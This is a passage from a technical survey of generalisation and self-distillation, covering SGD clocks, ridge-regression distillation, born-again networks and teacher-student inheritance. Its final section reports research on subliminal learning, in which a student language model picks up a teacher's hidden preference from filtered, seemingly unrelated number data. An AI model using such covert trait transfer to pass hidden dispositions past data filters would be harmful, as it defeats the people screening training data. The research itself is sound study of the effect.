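| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes through the data | $\mathcal T_{SGD}$ | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
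| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The gap stays above 20 points while the clock is below 1 and is much smaller once the clock passes 4. This explains why training for 5,000 passes had so little effect. It multiplied the clock by about 17, whereas a tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies it by 100. The long runs used one seed and five scales, and two of the other rows also used only one seed.

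Two settings with the same weight decay clock also had similar gaps. At a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with $\lambda=0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.001 with $\lambda=0.01$ both give $\mathcal T_{L_2}=0.94$, and the gaps were 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 at the higher learning rate increased the clock to 4.7 and cut the gap to 0.9 points. For Adam, the gap grew as the third clock fell. At batch sizes of 16, 128 and 256, the clock was 750, 94 and 47, and the gaps were 1.6, 4.3 and 5.3 points.

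Das and colleagues derived the clocks for linear networks and offer them only as a guide for residual networks. Even in the two-weight model, a large clock reading doesn't guarantee forgetting. When they trained that model with full-batch Adam, $D$ moved from −35 to about −27 and then stopped changing because the gradient vanished. With small batches, $D$ reached zero.

### Whether the two findings conflict

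Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the prior. Their experiment can't show this, because changing $\sigma_w$ probably changed the prior very little. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard size, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the function nearly unchanged, but it does change training. If the weights grow by a factor of $c$, the gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$, so the relative change in the weights at each SGD step shrinks by a factor of $c^2$. Going from a scale of 0.1 to 2.5 cuts this relative change 625-fold. The networks that performed poorly had roughly the same prior as the good ones but learned features much more slowly.

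This is still a problem for a strong version of the sampling claim. If the prior is nearly the same at every scale, so is the posterior, and it can't predict accuracies of both 85.0% and 58.6%. Low-learning-rate SGD must therefore depart from the posterior at some scales. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD likewise did much better than random search when the initialisation was standard, but not when the starting weights were large. Mingard and colleagues used ordinary settings, and the agreement they found between SGD and the posterior may not extend far beyond them. But even 58.6% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the prior could still explain why these networks generalise at all.

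Losing all trace of the starting weights is also compatible with sampling from the prior. An ideal sampler visits each function in proportion to its posterior probability, wherever it starts. Gradient descent with small steps and a little evenly spread noise behaves this way if it runs long enough, with weight decay acting as the prior over weights. The noise in SGD is uneven, so SGD only approximates this behavior. Zhang and colleagues' function-space theory also links SGD to sampling through noise, which speeds up learning in directions in function space that many weight settings can produce.

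### Separating the prior from the optimiser

A decisive experiment would need to change the prior and the optimiser independently, in networks small enough to measure $P_B$ by random search, such as those with seven binary inputs and a few training examples. Researchers could create several priors by changing the activation function or the weight scale of tanh networks, and adjust the learning rates so that the first steps change the outputs by similar amounts. They would train every version with every optimiser and estimate how often each function appears. If the prior mostly determines which functions networks learn, changing it should shift these frequencies by about as much as $P_B$ predicts, whichever optimiser they use. Differences between optimisers under the same prior would measure the optimisers' effect.

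The effect of the starting point needs a separate test. Two groups of runs could start from weights that already fit the training examples. One group would use weights found by random search, as in Peleg and Hein's experiment, and the other would use weights chosen to give wrong answers on other inputs. If both groups drifted to the frequencies that $P_B$ predicts, training would be sampling from the prior regardless of where it started. If both settled on functions that $P_B$ makes rare, the optimiser would be adding a preference. If the groups still differed after training, the final function would depend on the starting point.

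## Self-distillation in regression

Self-distillation changes the labels, which stayed fixed in all the experiments so far. A student model trains on the predictions of a teacher, an already trained model with the same architecture. The student often does better on new data than the teacher, which is puzzling because it receives no information that the teacher lacked. Regression with a penalty is simple enough that we can work out exactly how the two differ.

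### What each fit keeps

The basic procedure is to fit a function to the labels with a penalty, replace the labels with the function's predictions on the same inputs, and fit again from scratch. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed what happens when one repeats this. Each fit minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+c\,\|f\|^2,$$

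where $c$ is the strength of the penalty and $\|f\|$ is a kernel norm like the one in the kernel regime. As before, the labels split into patterns, each with an eigenvalue $d$. Suppose the labels contain an amount $z$ of a pattern and the predictions contain an amount $a$. Apart from a common factor of $1/n$, the pattern then contributes $(a-z)^2+c\,a^2/d$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

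$$a=\frac{d}{c+d}\,z.$$

Each fit multiplies the pattern by this factor again. The table shows how much remains of a strong pattern ($d=1$) and a weak one ($d=0.1$).

| Procedure | Strong pattern kept | Weak pattern kept |
|---|---|---|
| One fit, $c=0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Two fits, $c=0.1$ | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Three fits, $c=0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| One fit, $c=0.7$ | 0.59 | 0.125 |

Three fits with $c=0.1$ remove as much of the weak pattern as a single fit with $c=0.7$, but much less of the strong one, so repeated fitting filters more selectively.

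Mobahi and colleagues contrast this with early stopping, which they define as accepting a larger training error. That is equivalent to a single fit with a larger $c$, which can favour the strong pattern by at most a factor of ten, the ratio of the eigenvalues. Stopping gradient descent early has the same limit, although it does better than the single fit in this example. By the time gradient descent has learned 12.5% of the weak pattern, it has learned 74% of the strong one, almost as much as remains after three fits. Self-distillation has a much larger effect than early stopping only after many rounds, with ten fits favouring the strong pattern by a factor of nearly 400.

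### How retraining can help without new data

Any single fit that adds a penalty $p\,a^2$ for a pattern keeps a fraction $1/(1+p)$ of it. Running $t$ fits with the same $c$ therefore has exactly the same effect on the training predictions as one fit with

$$p=\Big(1+\frac cd\Big)^t-1.$$

After one fit, $p$ is 0.1 for the strong pattern and 1 for the weak one. After three fits, it is 0.33 for the strong pattern and 7 for the weak one. Self-distillation thus changes the regulariser without adding information about the target, so it helps only if the new regulariser suits the data better.

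Suppose the true labels contain one unit of the first of two patterns and none of the second, and the training labels add noise with variance 0.2 to each. If a procedure keeps a fraction $k_1$ of the first pattern and $k_2$ of the second, its expected squared error is $(1-k_1)^2+0.2\,(k_1^2+k_2^2)$.

| Fits with $c=0.1$ | Error, signal in strong pattern | Error, signal in weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
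| 1 | 0.224 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.712 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.973 |

When the signal is in the strong pattern, two or three fits give a lower error than even the best single fit, which has $c\approx0.28$ and an error of 0.184. When the signal is in the weak pattern, every extra fit increases the error. Without noise, extra fits would increase the error in both cases. Extra fits change nothing for a model that fits its labels exactly, because its predictions on the training inputs are those same labels.

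### Collapse

With a fixed $c$, the predictions shrink towards zero but never reach it. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix the training error at a tolerance $\epsilon$ and choose a new $c$ in each round to achieve it. As the labels shrink, the same error becomes larger relative to the labels, so $c$ has to rise. Once the mean squared label is no larger than $\epsilon$, the zero function meets the tolerance and has the smallest norm, so it is the solution in that round and every later one.

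Suppose the labels of two training examples contain one unit each of the strong and weak patterns, and $\epsilon=0.04$. Over five fits, $c$ rises from 0.04 to 0.06, 0.14, 0.44 and 1.0. The sixth fit gives the zero function.

Mobahi and colleagues proved that the number of rounds before collapse, not counting the first fit, is at least

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared label}}{\epsilon}}-1\right),$$

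where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. This guarantee can be very loose. In the example it comes to 0.4 rounds, although four rounds succeed. They also fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, using a penalty on curvature. Self-distillation first improved the fit and then made it too smooth, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit.

The theory describes neural networks only to the extent that they behave like kernel models. If a network's features change during training, the patterns and eigenvalues can differ from one round to the next.

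### Mixing the original labels back in

In practice, the student often trains on a mixture of the original labels $y$ and the teacher's predictions $\hat y$:

$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-\xi)\,y+\xi\,\hat y.$$

If every round uses the same $\xi$ between 0 and 1, the original labels keep returning and the predictions can't shrink to nothing. For fixed $c$, the fraction of a pattern that survives settles at

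$$\frac{d}{\frac{c}{1-\xi}+d}.$$

With a fixed $\xi$ between 0 and 1, endless self-distillation keeps what a single fit with penalty $c/(1-\xi)$ would keep. For $\xi=0.5$, this is equivalent to doubling $c$. The mixing prevents collapse, but in the long run it also loses the extra selectivity. To do better, $\xi$ has to vary between rounds or go outside the range from 0 to 1.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, worked out the best $\xi$ for one round. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. It shrinks each principal direction of the training inputs by the same factor $s=d/(c+d)$, where $d$ is now the variance of the inputs in that direction. A student with the same $c$ as its teacher keeps

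$$s\,\big(1-\xi+\xi s\big)=s-\xi\,s(1-s),\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(1-s)=-c\,\frac{ds}{dc}.$$

The student therefore moves away from the teacher in the direction that a small change in the penalty would have moved it. If $E(c)$ is the teacher's test error, the best weight and the resulting error are

$$\xi^*=-\frac{c\,E'(c)}{2D},\qquad E^*=E(c)-\frac{c^2E'(c)^2}{4D},$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained only on them. One round with the best $\xi$ improves on the teacher at every penalty where $E'(c)$ isn't zero. If the penalty is too weak, $\xi^*$ is positive. If it is too strong, $\xi^*$ is negative, and the new labels exaggerate the difference between the original labels and the teacher's predictions.

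In the example with the signal in the strong pattern, a badly tuned teacher with $c=0.7$ has an error of 0.242. The best weight is $\xi=-0.94$, so the new labels are $1.94\,y-0.94\,\hat y$. The student keeps 0.82 of the strong pattern and 0.23 of the weak one, and its error is 0.177, lower than that of the best single fit.

Mixing gives no gain at the best ridge penalty, because $E'(c)$ is zero there, so a student can beat tuned ridge regression only by starting from a different penalty. Dang and colleagues proved that a student can do this if $D<\tfrac12c^2E''(c)$ at the best ridge penalty. The condition held on datasets of blog comments and air quality, where self-distillation beat tuned ridge regression. It failed on crime statistics and on image features from a pretrained network, where self-distillation gave no overall gain.

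### How many rounds are enough

In the example, the lowest error possible with any choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$ is 0.167, which requires keeping 0.83 of the strong pattern and none of the weak one. One round achieves this with $c=0.039$ and $\xi=3.55$, which makes the new labels $3.55\,\hat y-2.55\,y$. The teacher keeps 0.718 of the weak pattern, and $3.55\times0.718-2.55$ is almost zero, so the weak pattern vanishes from the new labels. Two adjustable numbers, $c$ and $\xi$, are enough to control two patterns. More patterns generally require more rounds, because each round adds another $\xi$.

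Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) proved a general version for linear regression in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, with error measured on the training inputs. If the inputs vary in $r$ directions with distinct strengths, $r$ rounds with suitable weights are enough to reach the lowest error possible for any method that rescales those directions separately. In favourable cases, where the signal lies along a single direction, this error is smaller by a factor proportional to $r$ than the error of ridge regression or one round of self-distillation. Most of the gain comes from less label noise reaching the predictions. If all the directions have equal strength, or if the signal is spread evenly over them, tuned ridge regression is already optimal.

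These gains can depend on extreme weights. On the air quality data, two rounds with weights of −0.9 and −16.2 reduced the squared error on test examples by 47%, from 2.01 for tuned ridge regression to 1.06. One round reduced it only to 1.99. In a synthetic test, the best weights grew as the directions became closer in strength, because treating directions of nearly equal strength differently takes larger corrections. On a dataset of household energy use, self-distillation did not help.

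Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) obtained a sharper result for error on new inputs in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*. They compared methods that rescale each principal direction of the training inputs by some function of its variance. This class includes ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and, in effect, regression on the leading principal components. In their main model, the inputs have the same variance in every direction except $s$ directions with larger, distinct variances, called spikes. The number of inputs per example, $p$, and the number of examples, $n$, go to infinity with a fixed ratio.

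The best function for this model is a polynomial of degree $s$ divided by one of degree $s+1$. Ridge regression gives $1/(x+c)$, which has the right form only for $s=0$, and each round of self-distillation can raise both degrees by one. Lecoiu and colleagues proved that the best function can be reached in $s$ rounds but no fewer. The result requires the signal to have a component along every spike and another outside them, and it excludes some borderline spike strengths.

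If there are no spikes, the best method is ridge regression with

$$c=\frac pn\cdot\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{squared length of the true weights}},$$

and self-distillation cannot improve on it. With spikes, the possible gain depends strongly on $p/n$. For one spike, the largest calculated reduction in error relative to tuned ridge regression was 45% in an example with $p/n=10$ and 4% in an example with $p/n=0.5$.

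The optimal procedure is quite different from what most people mean by self-distillation, because each round has its own penalty and $s$ of the $s+1$ penalties are negative. If all rounds share one penalty, no finite number of rounds reaches the optimum, but enough rounds can get arbitrarily close to it, even when the inputs have a more general covariance.

Lecoiu and colleagues show that the optimum doesn't require self-distillation either, because a weighted sum of $s+1$ ordinary ridge regressions with different penalties gives the same predictions. They leave open whether self-distillation has any advantage over fitting such a function directly. This supports the view that the benefit comes from the regulariser rather than from learning from one's own predictions as such.

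### Label noise

Noisy labels are the main reason to remove weak patterns. The best procedure may even subtract the original labels, as in the example with $\xi=3.55$. Dang and colleagues credit Das and Sanghavi with showing in 2023 that the best $\xi$ can exceed 1 when the labels are very noisy.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, studied how noise and signal fade over many rounds. They use the original labels only in the first round. In each later round, they draw new unlabelled inputs, label them with the previous model and fit a new model to these labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights. Because $p$ is larger than $n$, the inputs in one round don't cover every direction, and the new model loses whatever its teacher had learned in the directions they miss. Exact fitting therefore changes the model, whereas it has no effect when the inputs stay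 the same.

For one spike with variance $v$, with every other direction having variance 1, let $\tau=p/n-1$. If the true weights point along the spike, the fraction of the signal left after $t$ rounds is

$$\Big(\frac{v}{v+\tau}\Big)^{t+1},$$

while the error due to the original noise is divided by $p/n$ in each round. Each round also adds a small error from its random choice of inputs. The table applies the formulas to $v=25$, $p/n=2$, true weights of length 1 and noise variance 4.

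| Rounds after the first fit | Error from lost signal | Error from noise and random inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best here. A stronger spike preserves the signal for longer. Without a spike, signal and noise fade at the same rate, so there is no U-shape.

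Training the student on new inputs doesn't always help. Dang and colleagues compared students trained on the teacher's own inputs with students trained on the same number of new ones, mixing each student with the teacher in the best proportion. When the inputs had equal variance in all directions and the signal had no preferred direction, reusing the old inputs worked at least as well at every penalty. They didn't analyse the case where unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones.

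In classification, a teacher can also correct wrong labels. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) analyses a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points, some of which have flipped labels. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous, but the results agreed well with simulations. Without label noise, one round of self-distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noise, the gains were larger, and students trained on the teacher's yes/no answers often gained about as much as students trained on its probabilities. This suggests that most of the benefit in this model came from cleaner labels, and that the extra detail in the probabilities contributed little. Too many rounds again made performance worse.

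Rounding predictions to yes or no is non-linear, so the equivalence with a single penalised fit no longer holds. The student still receives no outside information. The teacher can correct a flipped label only because it has learned from other examples that suggest a different answer.

### Choosing the number of rounds

The simplest way to choose the number of rounds is to test each round's model on held-out examples with original labels and keep the best. The mixing weights are harder to choose, because a grid search over several of them quickly becomes impractical. Pareek and colleagues avoid most of the search because, for a fixed penalty, the error after one round is a quadratic function of the mixing weight $\xi$. The validation errors of students trained with $\xi=-1$, 0 and 1 therefore determine the parabola and its minimum. With more rounds, the error is still quadratic in suitable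 combinations of the weights.

Generalised cross-validation makes a held-out set unnecessary. Errors on the training examples are too small because the model has already fitted those labels, so the method enlarges them:

$$r=\frac{y-\hat y}{1-\mathrm{df}/n}.$$

For ridge regression, $\mathrm{df}$ is the sum of $d/(c+d)$ over all directions and measures how flexibly the model fits its labels. With 100 examples and $\mathrm{df}=50$, every error doubles. Dang and colleagues calculate these enlarged errors for the teacher, $r$, and for a student trained only on the teacher's predictions, $q$. They then choose the $\xi$ that makes $(1-\xi)\,r+\xi\,q$ as small as possible:

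$$\hat\xi=\frac{r\cdot(r-q)}{\|r-q\|^2}.$$

This takes one teacher and one student, and the estimate approaches the best $\xi$ as the dataset and the number of inputs grow.

Wu and colleagues extended the method to estimate the test error after each round, so that one can stop at the lowest estimate. In their simulations, the estimates followed the U-shaped curve closely. Lecoiu and colleagues instead let the maximum number of rounds grow slowly with $n$, for example in proportion to $\ln n$, and chose all the weights together. They proved that the resulting error approaches the lowest that any continuous rescaling of the principal directions can achieve.

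All these methods compare predictions with the original labels, even if those labels are noisy. A student's error on its teacher's predictions would be a poor guide to when to stop, because a student can match its teacher almost perfectly while both lose the signal.

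## What a student network inherits from its teacher

In the regression examples, retraining helped only because it changed the regulariser. A deep network also learns its own features, so a student may learn features from its teacher that it would not have learned from the labels. It can pick up the teacher's errors too, or preferences of the teacher that have no visible connection to the training data.

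### Born-again networks

Researchers first used distillation mainly to compress a large network into a smaller one. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) instead trained a teacher on the true labels, then trained a student with the same architecture and new random weights to match the teacher's predictions. They tested four sizes of DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives test errors in percent.

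| Weights in network | Teacher | Student | Student, wrong-class predictions shuffled | True labels, weighted by teacher's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Two language models also improved, but only when the students trained on the true next words as well as the teacher's predictions.

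A popular explanation is that a teacher's predictions carry information about which classes are similar. The label for a picture might be just "cat", whereas a teacher might assign probabilities of 90% to cat, 9% to dog and 1% to lorry. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the student's score for class $i$ is $q_i-p_i$, where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $p_i$ the teacher's, so the student gets a separate correction for every class.

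The last two columns test this explanation. Shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes destroys the information about which classes are similar, yet the students kept between a quarter and three fifths of the gain. In the last column, the students trained on true labels but gave more weight to examples on which the teacher was confident. This helped two networks, made no difference to one and harmed the largest. Class similarity therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the benefit.

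Furlanello and colleagues also used each student as the teacher of the next. The gains levelled off after a few generations, though averaging the predictions of several generations reduced the error further. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging networks trained independently from scratch works even better.

### The multi-view account

One possible reason is that independently trained networks learn different features. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) bases this explanation on images that contain several features, any one of which is enough to classify them. For example, a car can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows.

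Suppose there are two classes. The first has features $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the second has features $v_3$ and $v_4$. Both features of the correct class are visible in 80% of images, only the first feature in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Each image also contains a faint trace of one feature from the other class, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

A network trained on labels quickly learns one feature per class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$, depending on its random starting weights. With these two features it classifies 90% of the training images correctly, and the gradient from those images then almost vanishes. The other 10% are too few for it to learn the missing features, so it memorises them. It ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. A network with another random seed might learn $v_2$ and $v_4$ instead, and an average over enough networks covers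 all four features.

The faint traces let a student learn the missing features. Suppose an image of the first class contains a trace of $v_3$, a feature of the second class. An average of many networks gives the image a score of 2 for the first class and 0.1 for the second. A student that recognizes the second class only by $v_4$ would give the second class a score of 0. It already classifies the image correctly, but it has to learn $v_3$ to match the 0.1.

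A single teacher can help in the same way. Let $\mu$ be the share of images with only one clear feature. One network gets half of these wrong, so its error is $\mu/2$. Two networks with different seeds learn different features for about half of the classes. A student that adds its teacher's features to its own has both features for those classes and only one for the rest, so its error is $\mu/4$. In the example, $\mu$ is 20%, and the error falls from 10% to 5%.

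Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a single network's error lies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, and that self-distillation reduces it to at most $0.26\mu$. Their main assumptions are:

- There are many classes, each with two features, and all the features are at right angles to one another.
- Each feature occupies a few patches of the image, and the rest contains noise. No labels are wrong.
- Features of other classes appear occasionally, but more weakly than those of the correct class.
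- The training set has some single-feature images of every class, but too few to teach the missing feature.
- The network has two layers, with convolutions and a smoothed ReLU.
- For self-distillation, the two features of a class are about equally strong, so that each is equally likely to be learned first.

The self-distillation theorem does not quite describe a born-again network. The theorem's student first trains on the labels and then learns to match a second network, whereas a born-again student starts from scratch and may never see the labels. The theorem also uses a matching loss that can raise the student's scores towards the teacher's but never lower them, and it requires a very large number of classes. With Allen-Zhu and Li's example values, the "missing" feature of a single-feature image has a relative strength of $k^{-0.01}$ for $k$ classes, which is still 0.95 for 100 classes,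 though the proof allows other values.

Their experiments fit the account fairly well. A residual network averaged 76.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, 78.1% after self-distillation, and 79.0% when distilled from an average of ten networks. Ten distilled students were individually better than ten ordinary networks, but averaging the students' predictions gave slightly lower accuracy than averaging the ordinary networks' (80.4% against 81.1%), as one would expect if the students had all learned much the same features. Self-distillation improved all six architectures on both CIFAR datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it improved only three of nine kernel models, which can't learn new features. That comparison favours the networks somewhat, because the kernel students had to beat the best of ten models rather than the average. The account also leaves one of the born-again results unexplained. If students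 learn from faint traces of particular classes, shuffling the wrong-class probabilities should remove the benefit, but it removed only part of it.

### Distilling one architecture into another

A teacher with a different architecture can pass on solutions that the student would rarely find by itself. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested them on shifted or rescaled digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so a shift hardly affects it, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel.

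| Network | Ordinary digits | Rescaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected, fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |

The students trained on their teachers' predictions for ordinary digits only. Even so, learning from the convolutional teacher closed about two thirds of the gap on rescaled digits and a little under a quarter on shifted ones. Most of this improvement came from the teacher's architecture, since a fully connected teacher helped much less.

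Abnar and colleagues found a similar effect in language. They trained networks to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is misleading. An LSTM, which reads one word at a time, got 97.7% right and a transformer got 95.4%. With an LSTM as its teacher, the transformer reached 96.0%, while a transformer teacher made almost no difference. Distillation also made the students' internal representations more like their teachers', although the students had seen only the teachers' outputs.

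These students acquired the effects of a bias on one task. The fully connected network still has separate weights for every pixel, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would handle shifted images better after retraining on a new task without the teacher. Distillation also didn't help the convolutional students, which did slightly worse with either teacher than without one.

### Students that exaggerate

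A student often differs from its teacher in a consistent direction. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the two networks' confidence on each example in more than 20 image and language settings. When an image teacher had low confidence in its answer, the student's confidence was usually even lower. In most of the language settings, students were more confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers' confidence was already high. These differences appeared even when both networks had the same architecture and the student could have matched the teacher exactly.

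Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to learn strong patterns faster, which retraining amplifies much as repeated penalised fits do. They proved this for linear regression with early stopping. For example, if two patterns have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, a teacher that has learned 86% of the strong pattern has learned 18% of the weak one. If the teacher continues training to time 3 and a student then learns from its outputs, the student has learned only about 6% of the weak pattern when it reaches 86% of the strong one. They observed the same tendency in the first-layer weights of small networks trained on digits.

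Exaggeration helps when the weak patterns are mostly noise. In a version of CIFAR-100 with some wrong labels, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels and the student had even less. The student's test accuracy was about 3 points higher than the teacher's.

Distillation does harm when the teacher has not yet learned something useful. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher to fit all of CIFAR-100 and another to fit only half of it. Distillation helped the first teacher's students and hurt the second's. Switching to the true labels partway through training helped the second teacher's students and hurt the first's. This may explain why self-distillation often fails on ImageNet, where a standard 18-layer teacher classifies only 78% of its training images correctly.

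*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student trained to imitate a teacher with a systematic error can inherit that error however many examples it sees. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), when a teacher trained to avoid a misleading feature still relied on it somewhat, its student sometimes relied on it more. Students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged on unfamiliar ones, so the good transfer to rescaled digits may not be typical.

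### Teachers with random weights

All of these teachers had learned something worth copying. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) instead used untrained teachers with random weights. The students learned to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on ordinary unlabeled images. To measure what a network had learned, the team froze it and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation, a method called linear probing.

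| Dataset and network | Raw pixels | Random teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 39.0% | 35.5% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 39.0% | 36.6% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 14.1% | 11.6% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 14.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |

The students' representations were better than both the teachers' and the raw pixels. Since the teachers contained no information about the images, the improvement must come from how gradient descent changes this kind of network when it is trained on real images. As further evidence, students trained on more images had better representations, and students trained on pure noise did not improve on their teachers.

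A student's starting weights also affected how much it improved. The students in the table began almost exactly at the teacher's weights, where the loss is already close to its minimum of zero. They still moved a considerable distance and settled at a different local minimum, with a higher loss than the teacher's weights but a better representation. Students that started from independent random weights also improved considerably, but less. Sarnthein and colleagues could not fully explain why starting close to the teacher helps.

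The trained students resembled networks in the first epochs of ordinary training. The team trained several copies of one student further on true labels, each with the images in a different order. The resulting networks were so similar that averaging their weights hardly raised the error. Networks that start from random weights normally gain this property only after training on labels for a while, so part of early training seems to depend on the images and not on the labels. However, a probing accuracy of 46% or 52% is far below the roughly 95% that a fully trained network reaches on CIFAR-10, so this effect can account for only a small part of what networks learn.

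### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any explicit references to the animal and trained a student on the rest. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the student acquired the preference if it had started from the same base model as the teacher, but not if the two models had been initialised independently.

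They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start could matter. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student both start at weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $L_T$:

$$\Delta=\theta_T-\theta_0=-\eta_T\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

The student then takes one step to match the teacher's output on some input $u$, which can be anything at all. If $J$ contains the gradients of the outputs on $u$ at $\theta_0$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With squared error, the student's weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, so

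$$\Delta\cdot(\text{student's step})=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0,\qquad \text{change in }L_T\approx-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\|J\Delta\|^2\le0.$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's, and to first order it can't increase the teacher's loss. Suppose the teacher's step is $\Delta=(0.1,\,0.2)$ and $J=(1,\,-0.2)$. Then $J\Delta=0.06$, and the student moves by $\eta\,(0.06,\,-0.012)$. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the two steps is still positive, at $0.0036\,\eta$. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, that accounts for most of the difference between their outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

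The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. A simple experiment by Cloud and colleagues can be used to study longer training. A network for handwritten digits has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains only on the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise.

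Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, although they had never trained on a digit or a label. The gradient the students followed was nearly perpendicular to the one that would have taught them digits. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small alignment causes the transfer. A milder intervention, which kept the extra outputs close to their starting values early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

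*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why noise images work so well here. The student can learn from an input only if the input activates the parts of the network that the teacher changed, and noise activates nearly all of them. Noise was useless with random teachers because those students had to learn from the images, whereas here the information comes from the teacher's weights. The same analysis predicts that transfer improves with more extra outputs, because each one reveals another direction in the teacher's last hidden layer. Experiments confirmed the improvement.

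### Language models with different starting points

As late as August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, unless training on similar data produces the relevant internal structures in both models. Tang and colleagues then tested many pairs of small language models that shared some properties and not others. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student, where controls were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives results for students trained on number sequences, mostly with models from the Pythia family.

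| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

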